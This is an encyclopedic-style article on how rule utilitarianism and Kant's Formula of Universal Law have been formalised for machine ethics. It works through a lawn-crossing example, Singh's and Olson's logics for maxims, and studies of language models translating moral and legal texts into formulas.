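# Rule Utilitarianism and Kant's Universal Law in Computational Agents

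## Theories that judge what everyone does

Rule utilitarianism and Kant's Formula of Universal Law are moral theories that judge an act by what would happen, or what one could consistently will, if everyone in the same position acted the same way. Rule utilitarianism is a branch of consequentialism, the family of theories that make right and wrong depend on how good the outcomes are. The Formula of Universal Law is the first statement of the Categorical Imperative, which Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held to be the foundation of morality, and on the usual reading it does not depend on outcomes. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral standards into computer programs, have worked with both theories. Both are difficult to express with the researchers' tools, because most formal models of a decision-maker compare one agent's options and take everyone else's behaviour as given.

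### One act, or everyone's

Act evaluation means judging one act by its own features or effects while holding the behaviour of others fixed. Its best-known form is act-consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if some available alternative would have done more good. Collective assessment means judging an act by the pattern of behaviour it belongs to when others act the same way.

Act evaluation and collective assessment can lead to different verdicts on small acts that do damage only in bulk. In *What If Everyone Did That?*, Salomon (2025) imagines a man about to drop some trash on the sidewalk of a neighbourhood where most people carry theirs home. One more wrapper would leave the street as pleasant as before, and if most people littered, his restraint would not make it pleasant again. Either way, littering makes no difference to the street and saves him a little trouble, so act evaluation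 gives no obvious ground for objecting. Collective assessment does, because if everyone accepted a principle that permits littering whenever one's own litter makes no difference, each person would apply it correctly and the trash would still pile up.

### The two theories

Rule utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general adoption would produce the most welfare. This judgement has two stages, which George Berkeley distinguished in 1712. He wrote that the good of mankind guides the framing of the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, 2003). The first stage compares whole sets of rules, or codes, by the welfare each would bring, counting equal benefits equally, whoever receives them. Since nobody knows exactly what a code would bring about, the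 comparison usually uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of a single item with a 40% chance of +5 and a 60% chance of −3, whose expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

At the second stage one judges the act by the winning code and by nothing else. Hooker describes an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early yesterday. She did, nobody saw her go, and the truth will only annoy the boss. A calculation confined to this one answer favours the lie. If the best code forbids lying except to prevent a disaster, the truthful answer is right all the same. (Critics call this "rule worship".)

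Rule utilitarianism appears in machine ethics in slightly different versions. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) defines it by the consequences of a rule that "all or most agents" follow, then gives a test for programs under which an action is impermissible if it falls under a rule whose bad consequences outweigh the good ones over all its instances. That test is weaker than the definition, because a rule can do more good than harm and still be much worse than another rule that nobody has proposed for comparison.

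Kant's formula permits an agent to act only on a maxim that the agent can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, usually written as circumstances, act and purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating the formula as a procedure with four steps:

1. State the maxim of the proposed act.
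2. Recast it as a law of nature by which everyone in those circumstances acts that way. This is universalisation.
3. Ask whether one can so much as conceive of acting on the maxim in a world with that law.
4. If so, ask whether one could rationally will to act on it in such a world.

The lying promise fails at the third step. A man who needs money plans to borrow it on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone by nature made such promises whenever they would benefit, and everyone knew this, nobody would trust a promise, so the practice of promising that his plan depends on would not exist. A maxim of never helping other people passes the third step, because a world without help is conceivable, but Kant thinks it fails at the fourth. Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction these cases involve.

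*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) puts the formula into a formal logic for use by artificial moral agents. In its reading, an agent "can will" that everyone act on its maxim if it can imagine without contradiction a world in which everyone does. The paper warns against the easy misreading of "can will" as "would like", because asking whether the agent would want others to act as it does would be a version of the Golden Rule.

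A rule utilitarian measures the welfare in the imagined world and compares it with the welfare under other codes. A Kantian instead takes one maxim at a time and looks for a contradiction, and needs no measure of welfare to find one in the lying promise. John Stuart Mill rejected this distinction in 1861, arguing that Kant never finds a contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. O'Neill, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), replies that Kant's claim is about what agents can will for all. Someone who tries to will false promising as a law also wills the destruction of the trust that his own promise relies on, which is incoherent whether or not he minds the result. O'Neill grants that it remains controversial how many specific duties anyone can derive in this way.

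Some philosophers have sided with Mill. R. M. Hare called the Categorical Imperative "simply utilitarianism put into other words", because, he argued, a prescription for everyone must give everyone's wellbeing equal weight. This goes against the received view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant cites several passages in which Kant denies that the effects of an action give it moral worth. The dispute also matters for programming. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) summarises Kant's test as imagining a world where the action is law and calling the action wrong if that world is "unlivable". A program written to that summary would score how bad the imagined world is, so it would apply a rough test of consequences even though the test was labelled Kantian.

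### What a model of an agent contains

Formal work on either theory uses a few basic terms. A state is a description of the situation at a given moment, and an action is something an agent can do in it, such as "stop". A policy is a function from what an agent observes to what it does, such as "stop if the light is red, otherwise drive on". A joint action (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) lists one action for each of n agents. A utility function U assigns a number to each joint action in each state. The number may represent one agent's own good or, as in utilitarian models, the sum of everyone's welfare.

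In these terms, act evaluation holds every entry of the joint action fixed except one, and looks for the aᵢ that makes U largest. Collective assessment puts the same action or policy in every entry and evaluates the result. Most artificial agents use act evaluation. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares moral agents with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards which actions bring the most reward, and finds that the two are in the same logical position when deciding what to do. It also notes that, as a result, agents may each act rightly on their own but fail to act rightly together.

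A program can implement a moral test in two ways, which may look the same from outside. In the first, the agent runs the test itself. It represents its situation, models everyone acting the same way, evaluates the outcome and acts accordingly. In the second, the designer runs the test beforehand and gives the agent the resulting rule, such as "keep off the grass", which the agent follows while representing only itself.

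Consequentialists make a related distinction between the criterion that makes acts wrong and the procedure agents should use to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule consequentialism, almost none of them recommend calculating the best act on each occasion, even if they accept the act-consequentialist criterion. People often lack the information, gathering it may take more effort than the decision is worth, they make mistakes, and others would not trust someone who might break a promise whenever the calculation favored it. Arithmetic errors matter less for a program, but the other reasons apply fairly well. Effort is certainly a problem for programs too. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* says that Kant's test takes a great deal of computation, since the agent has to construct a theoretical world in which a condition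 applies to every agent.

Following an installed rule takes little computation, but the rule covers only the circumstances its designer thought of. Installed rules also fit rule utilitarianism better than they fit Kant. Berkeley's two stages can be divided between a legislator who chooses the rules and a subject who follows them. Kant addressed moral philosophy to the first-person question "What ought I to do?", and an agent that merely obeys a list does none of the reasoning he described, even if he would have endorsed every item on it.

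### A lawn and a hundred walkers

A case from Brennan and Lomasky, which Salomon discusses at length, makes it easy to illustrate these ideas with numbers. A man named Throckmorton is about to cut across a newly seeded lawn. Someone objects that the grass would die if everyone did so, and he answers that not everyone will, because most people are more likely than he is to obey signs. Most readers find this answer weak.

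Suppose that a hundred people can cut across the lawn. Each crossing is worth 1 unit to the walker. The lawn survives ten crossings and dies at the eleventh, and its loss costs 200 units. If k people cross, total welfare is k when k is at most 10, and k − 200 when k is larger. The effect of one more crossing then depends on how many others cross:

| Others who cross | Effect of one more crossing | Total with that crossing |
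|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 9 | +1 | 10 |
| 10 | −199 | −189 |
| 11 | +1 | −188 |
| 99 | +1 | −100 |

Act evaluation approves of Throckmorton's crossing if two others cross, and it does so for any other number except ten, because only an eleventh walker does harm. The last row shows that things can go wrong even when people correctly judge how many others will cross. When all hundred cross and all of them know it, each can correctly reason that the lawn is dead anyway and that staying off would just waste a unit. Every act passes, and the total is 100 − 200 = −100. The arrangement in which exactly ten people cross also passes, with a total of +10, because none of the ten could do better by staying off and nobody else could do better by joining them. Act evaluation gives no way of getting from the bad arrangement to the good one, because no one person can bring about the good one by acting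 differently.

Collective assessment compares patterns of action. "Nobody crosses" yields 0, which is better than the −100 from "everyone crosses". A shared policy can do better than any shared action, because people who follow the same policy may observe different things and so act differently. If walkers arrive one at a time and can see a counter, "cross if fewer than ten have crossed" yields +10. Without a counter, each could cross with a probability of 4%. On average four people would then cross, the chance of more than ten crossing is about 0.2%, and the expected total is about 3.6.

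Anyone who models the case therefore has to decide what the rule is. When the third walker sets out, her crossing fits both "cross the lawn" and "cross if fewer than ten have crossed", but the results of everyone following each rule differ by 110 units. Salomon discusses the same problem using another of Brennan and Lomasky's cases, in which a farmer named Dalrymple wants to become a dentist. There would be a famine if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone pursued their dreams in a community where plenty of people dream of farming. Both descriptions fit what Dalrymple does, so a program that universalises acts needs a principled way to choose between them.

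The model must also specify who follows the rule and what everyone else does. If the group is the ten residents of the nearest house and the other ninety people stay on the path, "everyone crosses" totals +10 and looks harmless. If three of the ninety also cross, the total falls to −187. Partial obedience can change the total just as abruptly. If ninety of the hundred people obey a rule against crossing and ten ignore it, the lawn survives and the total is +10, but if only eighty-nine obey, the lawn dies and the total is −189.

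Finally, the two theories judge the result by different standards, so they can disagree about the lawn. Total welfare is plainly lower if everyone crosses than if everyone refrains. For a Kantian, a maxim has a practical contradiction if its act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. The maxim "when I am in a hurry, I will cut across the lawn to save time" has no such contradiction, because if everyone adopts it the grass dies, but the way across is just as short and each walker still saves time. A contradiction appears only if the purpose includes more, such as saving time while keeping a green lawn to look at. A Kantian who wants to condemn the plain maxim must find another fault in it, perhaps at the fourth step.

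Salomon himself proposes fairness as the standard. He holds that people make an exception of themselves when they act in a way that would bring disaster, or destroy an important public good, if everyone acted that way in those circumstances. He counts this unfairness as one bad feature of the single act, to be weighed against its benefits. If the unfairness of crossing the lawn counts for 2 units, the third crossing comes to 1 − 2 = −1, and act evaluation now rejects it. This approach avoids the strict pacifist's mistake of following a rule that would work very well if everyone kept it, even when others do not. It saves a programmer less work than it may seem to, because the agent must still work out what would happen if everyone crossed in order to tell whether its own crossing is unfair.

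## How a rule or maxim is written down for a machine

Before a program can work out what would happen if everyone acted on a maxim, it needs a sentence that states the maxim. The wording of that sentence can decide the verdict. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) cites a familiar objection to Kant. If a man marries a man on the maxim that men are to marry men, the maxim seems to fail, because sexual reproduction would stop if all men acted on it. Kantians often answer that the critic has written down the wrong maxim. The man is marrying someone he loves because he wants to spend his life with him, and everyone can act on that maxim.

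A human critic can notice a mistake like this and start again, but a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formulas by fixed rules, works only from those formulas.

### Three parts or two

Singh stores a maxim as a triple (C, A, G) of its usual parts: circumstances, act and goal. For the lying promise, C is being short of cash, A is falsely promising to repay a loan, and G is getting easy money.

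Singh wrote the system in Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover, where each part has a type. Circumstances and goals are statements that are true or false at a possible world, meaning one complete way things could be. An act is a statement with a blank for the person who does it, so "runs" becomes "Sara runs" once Sara fills the blank. An agent s wills a maxim if s does the act whenever the circumstances hold:

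will (C, A, G) s ≡ at every world, if C then A(s)

To universalise the maxim, we replace s with every agent, but s appears only in the act and not in the circumstances C. If C is "Karli is short of cash", the formula has everyone making false promises whenever Karli is short of cash, regardless of their own finances. Writing the circumstances as C(s) fixes this, because each person then acts when the description fits that person.

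Taylor Olson's logic, in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, has only two parts, the act and its purpose. Karli wants to travel and plans to get the money by making her friend Jan a promise she will not keep:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

An agent who acts on such a maxim does the act, wills the purpose and believes the act is a cause of the purpose. Olson agrees that context plays a role in moral reasoning, but leaves circumstances out because they let people tailor a maxim to get the verdict they want. Olson leaves the question of how to add context safely to future work. The maxim must include the purpose because it distinguishes Karli cutting Jan with a knife to get her job from Karli, as a surgeon, cutting Jan with her consent to save her life.

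The two formats differ in who acts on the maxim in the imagined world. In Singh's formula for willing, the goal plays no part, so everyone who is short of cash makes false promises, including people who have no use for a loan. In Olson's, everyone who wills to have travel money makes them, including people with plenty in the bank. This difference hardly matters for the lying promise, since trust collapses either way, but it could matter a great deal for the lawn, where the damage depends on how many people cross.

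### How "Karli" becomes "everyone"

Karli's maxim cannot become a law just as it stands. A world in which everyone falsely promises Jan, at the same time and place, is an odd thing to test, and nobody proposing to lie to a friend has it in mind. Olson therefore replaces the names in the maxim with variables, by a purely mechanical procedure:

1. Collect the agent and every name that occurs in the purpose. For Karli's maxim the list is just Karli.
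2. Collect the names that occur in the act and are not already on that list. Here this is Jan.
3. Give each name its own variable of the right sort, so that agents stay agents and objects stay objects.
4. Put "for all" in front of the variables from the first list and "there is some" in front of those from the second.
5. Join the two halves with "if": whoever wills the purpose does the act.

The result is

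∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

or, in English, everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to someone. Jan has become "someone" because Karli needs only a person to deceive, and another friend would do as well.

In Olson's murder case, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, so that she is hired over Jan and holds the job securely. This time Jan's name occurs in the purpose, as does the job, so both get "for all". Under the resulting law, for any job, every candidate who wills to be hired over a rival murders that rival. Some rival therefore murders Karli, which spoils her plan.

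Suppose Karli instead states her purpose as holding the job securely, without mentioning Jan. Jan's name then occurs only in the act, and the law becomes "everyone who wills to hold a job securely murders someone". Somebody will die in that world, but the law doesn't imply that Karli will be the victim, and Olson's proof depends on her being the victim. One could add facts about who is likely to kill whom and try to rebuild the proof. Still, Karli's plan is the same, and leaving Jan out of its stated purpose is enough to break the argument against it.

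### True descriptions and tailored ones

Elizabeth Anscombe objected in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant's test is useless until someone stipulates what counts as a relevant description of an act. Any act has many true descriptions. Olson concedes the point, noting that "karli destroys a collection of cells" is true of Karli's murder of Jan, and that the maxim may come out permissible under that description. The background facts that produce the contradiction concern murder, so a prover cannot apply them to the destruction of cells unless someone also adds the premise that destroying these particular cells is murder.

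Onora O'Neill holds that the maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, so nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards. People mostly know whether they set out to kill a rival or to rearrange some cells, so her view helps identify their maxims. It helps less with a program, which acts on whatever description its designer or input routine supplied. Barbara Herman holds that agents come to the universal-law test with a trained sense of which features of a situation matter, which she calls rules of moral salience. If she is right, agents need some moral knowledge before they can apply the test. Olson accepts that the logic may reduce, but not eliminate, the moral intuition people must encode.

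The tailoring objection is that a maxim can be worded so that it passes the test. In Singh's example, a man's maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. If everyone adopts it, only people called John Doe lie, so lenders still trust everyone else, and probably most John Does too. The maxim therefore passes when it should fail. One can reply that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but Singh points out that someone must then define which circumstances are relevant.

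### Circumstances that already contain the act

While building the system, Singh found another restriction on inputs that Kant scholars had not discussed. A maxim is well formed if its circumstances contain neither its act nor its goal. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" is badly formed and would not help anyone decide what to do. Singh found that if the Formula of Universal Law also applies to badly formed maxims, the logic is inconsistent. An inconsistent logic makes a theorem prover useless, because every sentence, including "murder is obligatory", follows from a contradiction.

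The contradiction probably arises from maxims such as "when I am crossing the lawn, I will cross the lawn in order to live for ever". Anyone crossing the lawn automatically follows this maxim but never achieves its goal, so the maxim is ineffective and the formula prohibits it. The prohibition applies in the maxim's own circumstances, so it amounts to "given that you are crossing, you ought not to be crossing", which nobody can obey. Singh's base logic already includes the principle that ought implies can, so it rules out the obligation that the new axiom produces.

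The condition as Singh prints it is much stronger than its explanation in words:

well-formed (C, A, G) s ≡ at every world, not (if C then G) and not (if C then A(s))

In ordinary logic, "if C then A(s)" is false only where C is true and A(s) is false. To satisfy the formula at every world, a maxim therefore needs circumstances that always hold and an act that the agent never does. Such an agent never follows the maxim, so there is no world in which everyone follows it, and the claim "if everyone follows it, it is ineffective" is true only because its condition is never met. On this reading, the formula prohibits every well-formed maxim, including harmless ones. Requiring only that the circumstances hold without the act at some world, and without the goal at some world, would be closer to the explanation, but one would have to check again that the logic is consistent.

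### One crossing, three maxims

Karli reaches the newly seeded lawn on a Tuesday, in a hurry, after two other people have crossed. As before, a hundred people could cross, each crossing is worth 1 unit, and the eleventh crossing kills the grass, a loss of 200 units. Suppose that everyone is in a hurry, that people arrive one at a time, that there is only one Karli, and that people stay on the path unless following the law means crossing. Her act is crossing and her goal is saving time. All three of the following circumstances are true of her.

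| Circumstances, C(s) | Who crosses if everyone adopts the maxim | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| s is in a hurry | all hundred | −100 |
| fewer than ten have crossed before s | the first ten to arrive | +10 |
| the name of s is Karli and it is Tuesday | Karli | +1 |

The total for "in a hurry" depends on a fact that the maxim does not contain, namely how many people are in a hurry. If only eight are, the total is +8 and the lawn is fine. With "fewer than ten have crossed", the maxim itself makes each person's conduct depend on what earlier walkers did. The law about Karli governs one person and leaves the other ninety-nine alone. Their behaviour has to come from somewhere else in the model, and if they all cross anyway, the total is −100 and Karli's crossing improves it by 1. Universalising this maxim comes to almost the same thing as act evaluation. (Rule utilitarians run into a similar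 difficulty when they let rules become very fine-grained.)

As before, the "in a hurry" maxim leads to a practical contradiction only if the goal also includes having a green lawn to look at. The other two maxims pass with either goal, so the test does not rule out the special permission for Karli.

Olson's format handles the same crossing differently. It has no separate place for "in a hurry", but the purpose of saving time serves roughly the same function. The format replaces Karli's name with "everyone" and, if the act mentions Tuesday, replaces Tuesday with "some day", so her private exemption becomes a law for everyone, as Olson intended. The lawn's name causes trouble because the format replaces it too. If the name occurs only in the act, the law reads "everyone who wills to save time crosses some lawn", and a hundred people could obey it by crossing a hundred different lawns without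 killing any grass. If the purpose is to save time and keep this lawn green, the lawn moves to the other list, and the law requires everyone to cross every lawn they want to keep green.

The threshold of ten is harder to express because there is no slot for circumstances. Someone would have to define a special act, such as crossing-if-fewer-than-ten-have-crossed. They could then also define crossing-if-one's-name-is-Karli, and the name would remain because the procedure replaces names but doesn't change the definitions of acts.

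### Filters for relevance and for names

Singh suggests that future systems could use heuristics of "moral closeness" to decide which circumstances belong in a maxim. A simple heuristic would keep a circumstance only if it affects whether the act achieves the goal. This removes Karli's name and the day of the week, but it also removes the number of earlier crossers, which the best of the three maxims depends on, because she saves the same amount of time whether she is third or thirtieth. To keep the number, the programmer has to specify that the lawn's survival matters, which is the kind of moral judgement the test was supposed to provide. Total welfare does not separate good circumstances from bad ones either, since a rule that lets only ten named people cross scores +10, the same as the counter.

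Replacing names is more mechanical, and it handles the John Doe case if "John Doe" enters the formula as a name. It leaves in place a description that happens to fit one person, such as "the tallest resident of this street". It can also generalise too far. If a mother's maxim is to feed Tom so that Tom grows, replacing his name throughout gives a law under which everyone who wills any child to grow feeds that child. The law isn't limited to one's own children, because her maxim did not mention that Tom is her son.

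A designer might instead have the program learn which descriptions people find apt. Singh mentions machine learning as one way to obtain maxims, and Sanwoolu (2025) defends the idea philosophically. Sanwoolu grants that AI systems lack practical judgement, the capacity Kantians rely on to fit principles to cases, but argues that transformer models (the neural networks behind current language models) have a functional equivalent that lets them form maxims from morally salient facts. This approach would make the input richer, but it has a drawback for anyone who, like Olson, chose Kant's test to avoid inferring norms from what a population thinks. A model trained on human text may have learned from that population which facts are worth mentioning, and the choice of facts settles much of the verdict.

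### Language models as translators

Singh's example of the missing component is a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Some input routine has to turn the scene into a maxim, which may or may not include the hospital. Language models are the obvious candidates for this work, and one already does something close to it in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). Gemma-4 31B reads passages of text, extracts the moral dilemmas and writes each one as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold together. Its instructions are to make the two duties exclude each other when possible, for example by asserting X for one and not-X for the other. A model following these instructions may well find a strict conflict where a compromise was possible.

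Little is known about how often such translations go wrong. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, surveyed the existing benchmarks and found that almost none test whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of a new situation. Their own preliminary test, which addresses this only indirectly, gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion of a published moral argument and asked for the rest. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous answers. Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers, and five newer models reached 0.65 to 0.68 when each was given the instructions that suited it best. Removing the source passage barely lowered the scores and often raised them, apparently because the models already knew these arguments. They presumably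 also know Kant's example of the lying promise, so a good translation of his own examples would be weak evidence of how well a model would translate a maxim for a drone.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) raises a related concern that ordinary test cases usually highlight the morally important features already, so its new scenarios bury those features among irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) changes details that should not matter in 1,000 cases and compares the features that eight models list before and after. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed fairly stable, which is mildly encouraging. However, a model that omits the same important feature every time would also be stable, and the paper notes that such tests are better at detecting failures than at certifying success.

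The error rates for translating written rules come from law and administration, where the task should be easier because the text already states the norm. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, labelled 443 rules from institutional policies as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, and got 86.9% right. A simple statistical classifier using word counts and a few marker words got 90.3% right on the same rules. Mistral 7B mislabelled 22 of the 75 permissions (29%) as obligations, largely because "may" can express either permission or possibility. A moral agent that made this mistake would read "you may cross the grass" as "you must cross the grass", and universalising that rule would require everyone to cross.

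*Know Your Limits* (2026) studies language models that translate legal texts for a solver, and reports that they added axioms with no basis in the source, such as assumptions about harm. In 0.7% of cases for a GPT model and 4.4% for a Claude model, the model reasoned informally and overlooked a constraint that was present in the formal version, while the solver reached the right answer. These errors occurred in reasoning after translation, so they support giving the formula to a solver, but the percentages don't measure how often the formula itself is wrong.

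Translating the same rule twice may not give the same formula. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) found that outputs varied even when the researchers fixed the settings meant to make them reproducible. The researchers score each translated rule partly on whether its preconditions are appropriate, and preconditions are the legal counterpart of the circumstances in a maxim. An agent whose translations varied in this way could face the same lawn twice and test a maxim with the circumstance "in a hurry" the first time and "fewer than ten have crossed" the second.

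A translation error that makes the axioms contradict each other is easy to catch. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) uses a prover to try to derive "False" from the translated axioms, and if the prover succeeds, a language model revises them. A Kantian program would need this check more than most, because it treats a contradiction as proof that a maxim is wrong. If the background facts already contradict each other, every maxim fails, so the program has to test those facts alone before it adds the maxim and its law. A misplaced "everyone" or "someone" is harder to find. The same paper warns that axioms with the wrong quantifier can still prove a theorem, even though they are false when translated back into English.

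## Proving that a maxim cannot be a universal law

Once a program has a maxim and its corresponding law, it can check for a contradiction. Philosophers disagree about what Kant meant by "contradiction", and they usually sort the interpretations into logical, teleological and practical ones.

### What counts as a contradiction

On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could act on it in a world where everyone did. This test works well for acts that rest on a convention, such as making a lying promise. Singh contrasts these with natural acts, which depend only on the laws of nature, and gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If every mother did the same, killing would still be possible, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading.

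On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if making it a universal law would work against purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness. This test can rule out killing, but it requires a list of natural purposes, and anyone who doubts the list can reject the verdict.

On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, a maxim leads to the practical contradiction described earlier if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. If everyone made lying promises, the lender would not believe the borrower, who would get no money. Singh follows Korsgaard in applying this reading to the mother. To will sleep, she must will to be alive, and if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother could have killed her as an infant. This argument is looser than the one about promises. The mother did survive infancy, so killing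 her children would get her some sleep, and a contradiction appears only if her purpose includes the security of her own life.

Singh and Olson both choose the practical reading, mainly because it covers violent acts. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* adds that the logical reading needs a second, ad hoc kind of contradiction to cover them, and that the teleological reading depends on natural purposes, which are disputed. The practical reading also suits a program fairly well, because a prover can try to determine from ordinary facts about causes whether a given act still brings about a given purpose.

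### Earlier attempts

The oldest attempt that Singh and Olson discuss is from 1976, when Moshe Kroy used possible worlds to formalise parts of Kant's first two statements of the Categorical Imperative. According to Singh, Kroy's version of the first statement is that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. Olson describes it as a form of the Golden Rule, "Don't do to others what you don't want done to yourself". As Singh describes it, the principle rules out double standards but doesn't prohibit any particular act by itself, since a code that lets everyone murder satisfies it.

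In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Thomas Powers (2005) considered a program that tests a maxim for consistency, perhaps with the help of subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. He warned that such a test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. For example, "I will promise falsely to get money" contains no contradiction until someone adds facts about trust.

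*Prospects for a Kantian machine* (Powers, 2006) describes three ways a machine might apply the Formula of Universal Law: mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency. Under mere consistency, the machine simply deduces actions from facts. Commonsense practical reasoning uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, the machine can accept that lenders generally believe promises, but not conclude this about a lender who knows the borrower is a cheat. Coherency borrows from the theory of belief revision, which describes how to change a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. A new maxim would presumably have to fit the agent's existing commitments.

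Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, observed that Powers had not worked out any of these proposals in detail. They instead formalized Kant's second statement, the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating a person merely as a means and not also as an end. Their program represents a situation as a network of causes and effects. It allows an action if everyone the action treats as a means benefits from at least one of the agent's goals and is harmed by none of them. When Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money, the program rejects the loan because his goal harms her. The verdict would be the same if nobody else had ever broken a promise, because the test covers only one agent's act and not what would happen if others did the same. In the lawn example, the model makes the same mistake as act evaluation.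 It counts an act as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without that act. When all hundred people cross, the grass would still die if any one of them stayed off it, so no single crossing counts as a cause and the program allows them all.

### Singh's test

Singh returned to the Formula of Universal Law and added it to a deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The base logic is dyadic, so its obligations are relative to a context, and O{A|B} means that A is obligatory given B. The Kantian part takes about 100 lines of Isabelle code.

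As before, M is the maxim (C, A, G), and an agent s wills M if s does the act A whenever the circumstances C hold. Singh then defines:

effective M s ≡ at every world, s wills M if and only if G

not universalisable M s ≡ at every world, if everyone wills M, then M is not effective for s

The new axiom says that if a maxim is well formed and not universalisable, the agent is prohibited from acting on it.

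These definitions simplify when we evaluate them one world at a time, as the Isabelle proofs do. "Everyone" includes s, so s wills M in any world where everyone does. The maxim is then effective in that world if and only if G is true there. A maxim therefore fails Singh's test if there is no world where everyone wills it and its goal is true.

In this simpler form, the test no longer checks whether the act brings about the goal. It can also give the wrong result in worlds where the maxim's circumstances do not hold. If the borrower is not short of cash, everyone follows "when he is short of cash, promise falsely" without doing anything. If he inherits money in such a world, the goal is met while everyone follows the maxim, so the lying promise passes. Singh's proofs avoid this by assuming that the circumstances hold in every world. This assumption is labelled a technical detail in the code,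 but the argument against lying depends on it.

Singh checked the axiom with Nitpick, a program that searches for small models of a set of formulas. Nitpick found a model with one person and one world in which the base logic holds and the axiom does not, so the axiom does not follow from the base logic. With the axiom added, Nitpick found a model with two people and one world in which all the axioms hold, so the logic is consistent.

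### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Some critics of Kant complain that his ban on lying covers jokes. Korsgaard replies that a lie, unlike a joke, works only if someone believes it. Singh builds this difference into the goals of the two maxims. In both, the speaker knowingly utters a falsehood, but only the liar's goal requires that somebody believe it. Singh also assumes a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a particular falsehood if everyone utters it.

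In any world where everyone follows the liar's maxim, the circumstances hold, so everyone utters the falsehood. By the convention of trust, nobody believes it. The goal requires that somebody does, so the goal is false in every such world. The maxim is therefore not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it.

The printed Isabelle proof does not follow this argument. Its steps cite the three parts of the maxim, the claims that the maxim is well formed and that the circumstances always hold, and the new axiom. They cite neither the assumption that the maxim is a lie nor the convention of trust, so the same steps would show that any other well-formed maxim is prohibited. Singh does not comment on this. The likely cause is the overly strong condition for being well formed, which makes the goal false at every world. With the weaker condition suggested earlier, the prover would have to use the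 convention of trust, and the argument in the previous paragraph should still hold.

The proof that joking is permissible uses only the facts that the maxim is well formed and that the act is a joke. It does not use the Formula of Universal Law.

The murderer at the door is an old problem for Kant. Bill knocks and asks where Sara is, because he means to kill her. Sara is at home, and you could say that she is out. Critics argue that the Formula of Universal Law forbids the lie, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them and search the house. Korsgaard answers that Bill is hiding his intentions and must suppose that you do not know who he is. You are therefore lying to a liar, and the lie can still work when everyone tells such lies, because Bill does not think he is in the circumstances that call for one. (She accepts that this does not help with a murderer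 who announces his plan. In that case she thinks one should refuse to answer.)

Singh writes out three assumptions for this argument: Bill will not search the house if he believes Sara is out; people do not believe a statement that they think is a lie; and when everyone follows a maxim, people expect others to act on it in the circumstances they believe those others are in. Singh then uses Isabelle to show that lying to Bill is permissible, but notes in the code that these common-sense assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition and that the proof does not use them. By this account, the lie counts as permissible because no prohibition can be derived, and Korsgaard's reasoning about what Bill believes plays no part in the result.

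That account is still incomplete, because "permissible" normally means "not prohibited", and in ordinary logic failing to prove a prohibition does not prove that there is none. The proof cites two assumptions, that the murderer's maxim is well formed and that the murderer is at the door in every world, and neither is about your lie. If they yield a verdict on the lie, it may be because they contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. They would contradict each other if the act in the murderer's maxim is coming to the door, because the printed condition for being well formed implies that he never performs that act.

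### Eight tests

Singh also proposes eight tests of whether a formalisation is faithful to Kantian ethics, and runs them on the base logic alone, on Kroy's version and on the new system. The base logic passes none of them. Kroy's version passes two: it adds something to the base logic, and it makes obligations the same for everyone. Singh's system passes these and the other six:

- Obligations never contradict each other.
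- An obligation to do both A and B is the same as an obligation to do A and an obligation to do B.
- An act that not everyone could do is prohibited.
- The logic evaluates maxims, with their circumstances and goals, and not bare acts.
- The logic can show that a conventional act, such as a false promise, is wrong.
- The logic can show that a natural act, such as murder, is wrong.

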